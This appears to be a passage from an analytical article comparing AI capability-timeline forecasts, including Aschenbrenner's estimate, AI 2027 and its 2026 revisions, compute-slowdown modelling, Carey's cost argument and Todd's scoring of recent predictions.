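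In this model, rising investment drives most of the progress in the early years, and automated research drives most of it later. The start would be delayed if investors held back, and the end would be delayed by a wider gap between partial and full automation or by a few tasks that are hard to automate and hold up all the others.

### Adding up orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, needed only addition for the forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Between 2023 and 2027, Aschenbrenner expected two to three orders of magnitude from physical compute and one to three from better algorithms, with a best guess of about five in total. Fivefold yearly growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, the rates Epoch AI's data suggest, come to much the same over four years:

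4 × (0.70 + 0.48) ≈ 4.7 orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem in steps or operating a computer. He did not quantify it. He expected total progress to be about as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and thought it could plausibly produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In his forecast, automated researchers would then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

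In Aschenbrenner's forecast, compute and algorithms contribute about equally to progress up to 2027, but the final step to superintelligence depends almost entirely on automated research. A shortage of data would delay the first stage. He also recognised that spending could not keep multiplying into the 2030s, so if AI hadn't reached this level by about the end of the decade, it might take much longer.

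### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented their forecast as a dated story instead of a formula. In the story, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. They later noted that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The timeline depends on AI automating AI research, so superintelligence would arrive later if AI helps researchers less than expected.

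Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), have since checked the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected training compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly than before. When they included this slower growth, their model gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030, up to a year later.

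Their forecasts then moved earlier several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had lowered the horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years of human work to one. The second change reflected how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 seemed, and no measurement could have settled whether it was right.

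By August, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, preferred a method that doesn't need a required time horizon. It starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put this at 2 and assumed that uplift minus one would double every five months until uplift reached 20, the level of an automated coder:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028

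After a correction for one unusually strong model, staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would move the date to about November 2027. Two other methods, one based on time horizons and the other on company revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this agreement reassuring. It is limited evidence, though, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

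The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%. If nobody deliberately slows down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

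Several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. Among runs of the main model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when the runs also had to match a smaller acceleration in May, because AI's contribution then had to be growing less steeply. The result is therefore sensitive to one company's recent history.

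### Objections to the November revision

When an outcome had only a 4% chance under a model, the model may be wrong, but so may the measurement. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, argued in November 2026 that the measured acceleration may have an ordinary cause. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not show a similar change until late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, and the industry as a whole has not accelerated twice.

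Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI speeds up researchers as much as the forecast needs. An earlier analysis by Tadepalli found that AI would have to make each Anthropic researcher about seven times as fast to account for most of the acceleration. With that speedup, and under the same assumptions, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. That implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, although the comparison is with using GPT-5.2 rather than working without AI.

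The more fundamental objection is that METR studied progress towards automated AI research, which is a narrower goal than superintelligence. *AI 2027* treats going from AI that is superhuman at research to AI that is superhuman at everything as a matter of more of the same research. Sceptics have long argued that this step needs data from other fields, which AI systems can't collect just by writing better code. METR's evidence doesn't bear on that disagreement.

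Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data on the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, time horizons inferred from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* trajectory were more than 100 times as long as either company's figure. Some gap is expected because ordinary company work is messier than METR's tasks, but Naam found that the gap was widening.

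### A slowdown in compute growth, worked through

All these forecasts assume that computing power keeps growing for some years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), calculates how the dates change if computing power grows more slowly.

A plain extrapolation does not account for what speeds up or slows down progress. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, it reaches a month of human work after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years after o1's release. METR expected limits on compute to slow this growth somewhat and automated research to speed it up.

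Whitfill and colleagues noticed that compute had also grown at a steady exponential rate since 2018. They assumed the following:

- The time horizon depends on effective compute, and rises by a fixed percentage for each 1% increase in it.
- Algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones model, with experimental compute as the only input to research.
- Training compute and experimental compute keep the same shares of the total.

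The second assumption rules out self-sustaining acceleration, since extra AI labour has no effect. In the Jones model, efficiency then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of compute. Writing γ for the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute,

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves, and each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long. These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of fivefold yearly growth is about 2.2-fold, the square root of five.

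To test the first assumption, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained the models in its family with nearly the same methods, so the differences came mostly from compute. A single slope fitted both families well, with γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The slope flattened slightly for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

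A simplified calculation shows how the delay arises. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 doublings longer. The calculation assumes that the horizon doubles every 7 months until January 2028, and that compute growth then falls to a quarter of its old rate, so each doubling takes 28 months. It also assumes that the horizon at 80% reliability is a fifth as long as the horizon at 50%, so reaching a month at 80% takes another 2.3 doublings.

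| One-month horizon | Doublings left in January 2028 | Date on the old trend | Date with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% reliability | 2.1 | Early 2029 | Late 2032 | 3.6 years |
| At 80% reliability | 4.4 | Mid-2030 | Early 2038 | 7.7 years |

Each remaining doubling takes 21 months longer than before, so the harder milestone is delayed by more.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025, instead of assuming a single break in compute growth. In those projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. This moves the forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 on the old trend to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

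Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If staff numbers keep rising at their usual rate, halving compute growth slows the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. It matters more whether the benefit of extra compute shrinks at larger scales. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, as there were hints of in results from the largest models, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

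Progress since then has been faster than the 7-month doubling time implied. In April 2026, the best models reached a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability. If that horizon doubles every 131 days, METR's more recent estimate for the 50% horizon, it will reach a month in about May 2028, roughly when OpenAI's projections show compute growth starting to slow. The slowdown would then mostly delay milestones beyond a month. The forecasting model assumes a fixed link between compute and the horizon, so it can explain the faster trend only if compute growth sped up too. Better returns from research, such as those from reasoning models, would mean that the link isn't fixed.

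### Carey's argument from cost

Researchers had predicted much earlier that rapid compute growth would end. In 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every three and a half months, or growing more than tenfold a year.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that nobody could afford this for long. Computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the top of the trend, had cost about $10 million. The time left was therefore

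(1.1 to 1.4 years) × log₁₀(most that anyone would spend / $10 million)

Carey took $20 billion as the most that a company would spend on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. With that limit, the trend could continue for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak, which would allow five to six years. Specialised chips that made computing another thousand times cheaper would add three to four years. On these estimates, the trend had to end within ten years unless AI transformed the economy.

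OpenAI was more optimistic and expected several more years of growth. It pointed out that the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, and that companies could move chips from inference to training. The two sides worked from the same data. *On AI and Compute* describes how the trend had led some readers to expect huge advances soon and others to expect the opposite.

The trend ended sooner than Carey's limits required. In 2021 the post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the largest run had grown by less than one doubling since 2018, after about ten doublings in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) also concluded that the old growth rate could not last.

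Training compute began growing again, at about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, but it never caught up with the 2018 trend. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero equals 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 3,000 times as much, an average increase of 2.8-fold a year. The 2018 trend would have produced an increase of about 100 million-fold over the same period.

So Carey was right that the trend would end, but the cost limits don't explain when it did. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million to train, less than a thousandth of what Carey thought a company could spend. Companies stopped short because they had no reason yet to spend more. Once they did, they found far more money than Carey had allowed for. Amazon's capital spending in one quarter of 2026 was nearly four times the $20 billion limit, although that paid for much more than one experiment. Carey had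 described the limits as upper bounds, and they are of little use for predicting how soon growth will slow.

### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of AI progress up to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but expecting their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have worked well.

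Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs and that Todd joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
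| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most on both benchmarks, but still hadn't expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

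Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

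Cotra was also too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI models would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already above the long-run trend. Within two months, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined an earlier survey and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated a cybersecurity benchmark by 20 percentage points. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and the best model reached 81%. The largest miss was on revenue, which forecasters underestimated by about half. Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP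 and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

### Investment, compute or the yield of research

Both sets of forecasts were too low on revenue, and Wall Street raised its estimate of AI capital spending for 2026 by half in six months.

The forecasts were much closer on computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that compute had grown at about the rate *AI 2027* predicted, except perhaps in the largest training runs. As of February 2026, they thought no company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, from a year before, though they were very unsure. If the largest runs did fall behind while scores beat the forecasts, developers got more capability from each unit of training compute than forecasters expected.

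Todd's own explanation supports this. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since the first reasoning models would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued at the faster pace.

Todd also misread how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. On the mathematics benchmark in Epoch AI's example, each ECI point raised the odds by about 30%. A model that starts at 2% on such a benchmark would reach the following scores after a year:

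| Yearly progress | Score after one year |
|---|---|
| 6 ECI points, the old pace | 9% |
| 10 points, halfway between | 22% |
| 14 points, the pace since 2024 | 45% |

A forecaster who chose the middle pace would have underestimated progress by less than a third but predicted only half the actual score. Some of the large misses on benchmarks therefore come from modest errors about the pace of progress.

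Over a longer period, investment and research yield both matter. Cotra's assumptions from 2020 can be set against recent estimates:

| Yearly growth | Cotra's 2020 assumption, from 2025 | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 1.4× | 3.5× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | about 15× |

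On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about half of the difference, algorithms for slightly less than half and cheaper hardware for 7%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cotra assumed faster growth in spending before 2025 and the recent estimates mostly describe those years. But Cotra assumed too slow a rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency throughout.

None of this shows how much of the recent yield came from AI doing research. Cotra now thinks that if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, METR measured a change that has already happened and need not compound.

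### Limits that the record has not tested

Someone who expects compute growth to slow in 2028 and someone who expects no slowdown would have made the same forecasts for 2026, so Todd would score them the same. The limits that worry economists and engineers mostly come later, when companies need new chip factories or AI spending becomes too large a share of world output to keep growing at its current rate, so people who were too pessimistic about 2026 could still be right about 2030.

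The record also provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests. Revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons all rose partly because reasoning models and coding agents worked better than expected. A forecaster who underestimated this would have been too low on every measure, so a dozen misses may be little more evidence than one. The questions also concern commercial success and tasks that a computer can grade. None of them tests whether an AI system that excels at AI research will go on to exceed the best humans at nearly everything else, the question on which Tadepalli and the *AI 2027* team disagree most.

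Eighteen months is a short time for a trend to hold. The growth in compute that OpenAI described in 2018 had lasted six years, and a forecaster who extended it in any of those years would have scored well. But it stopped almost immediately afterward, even though none of the known limits was close.
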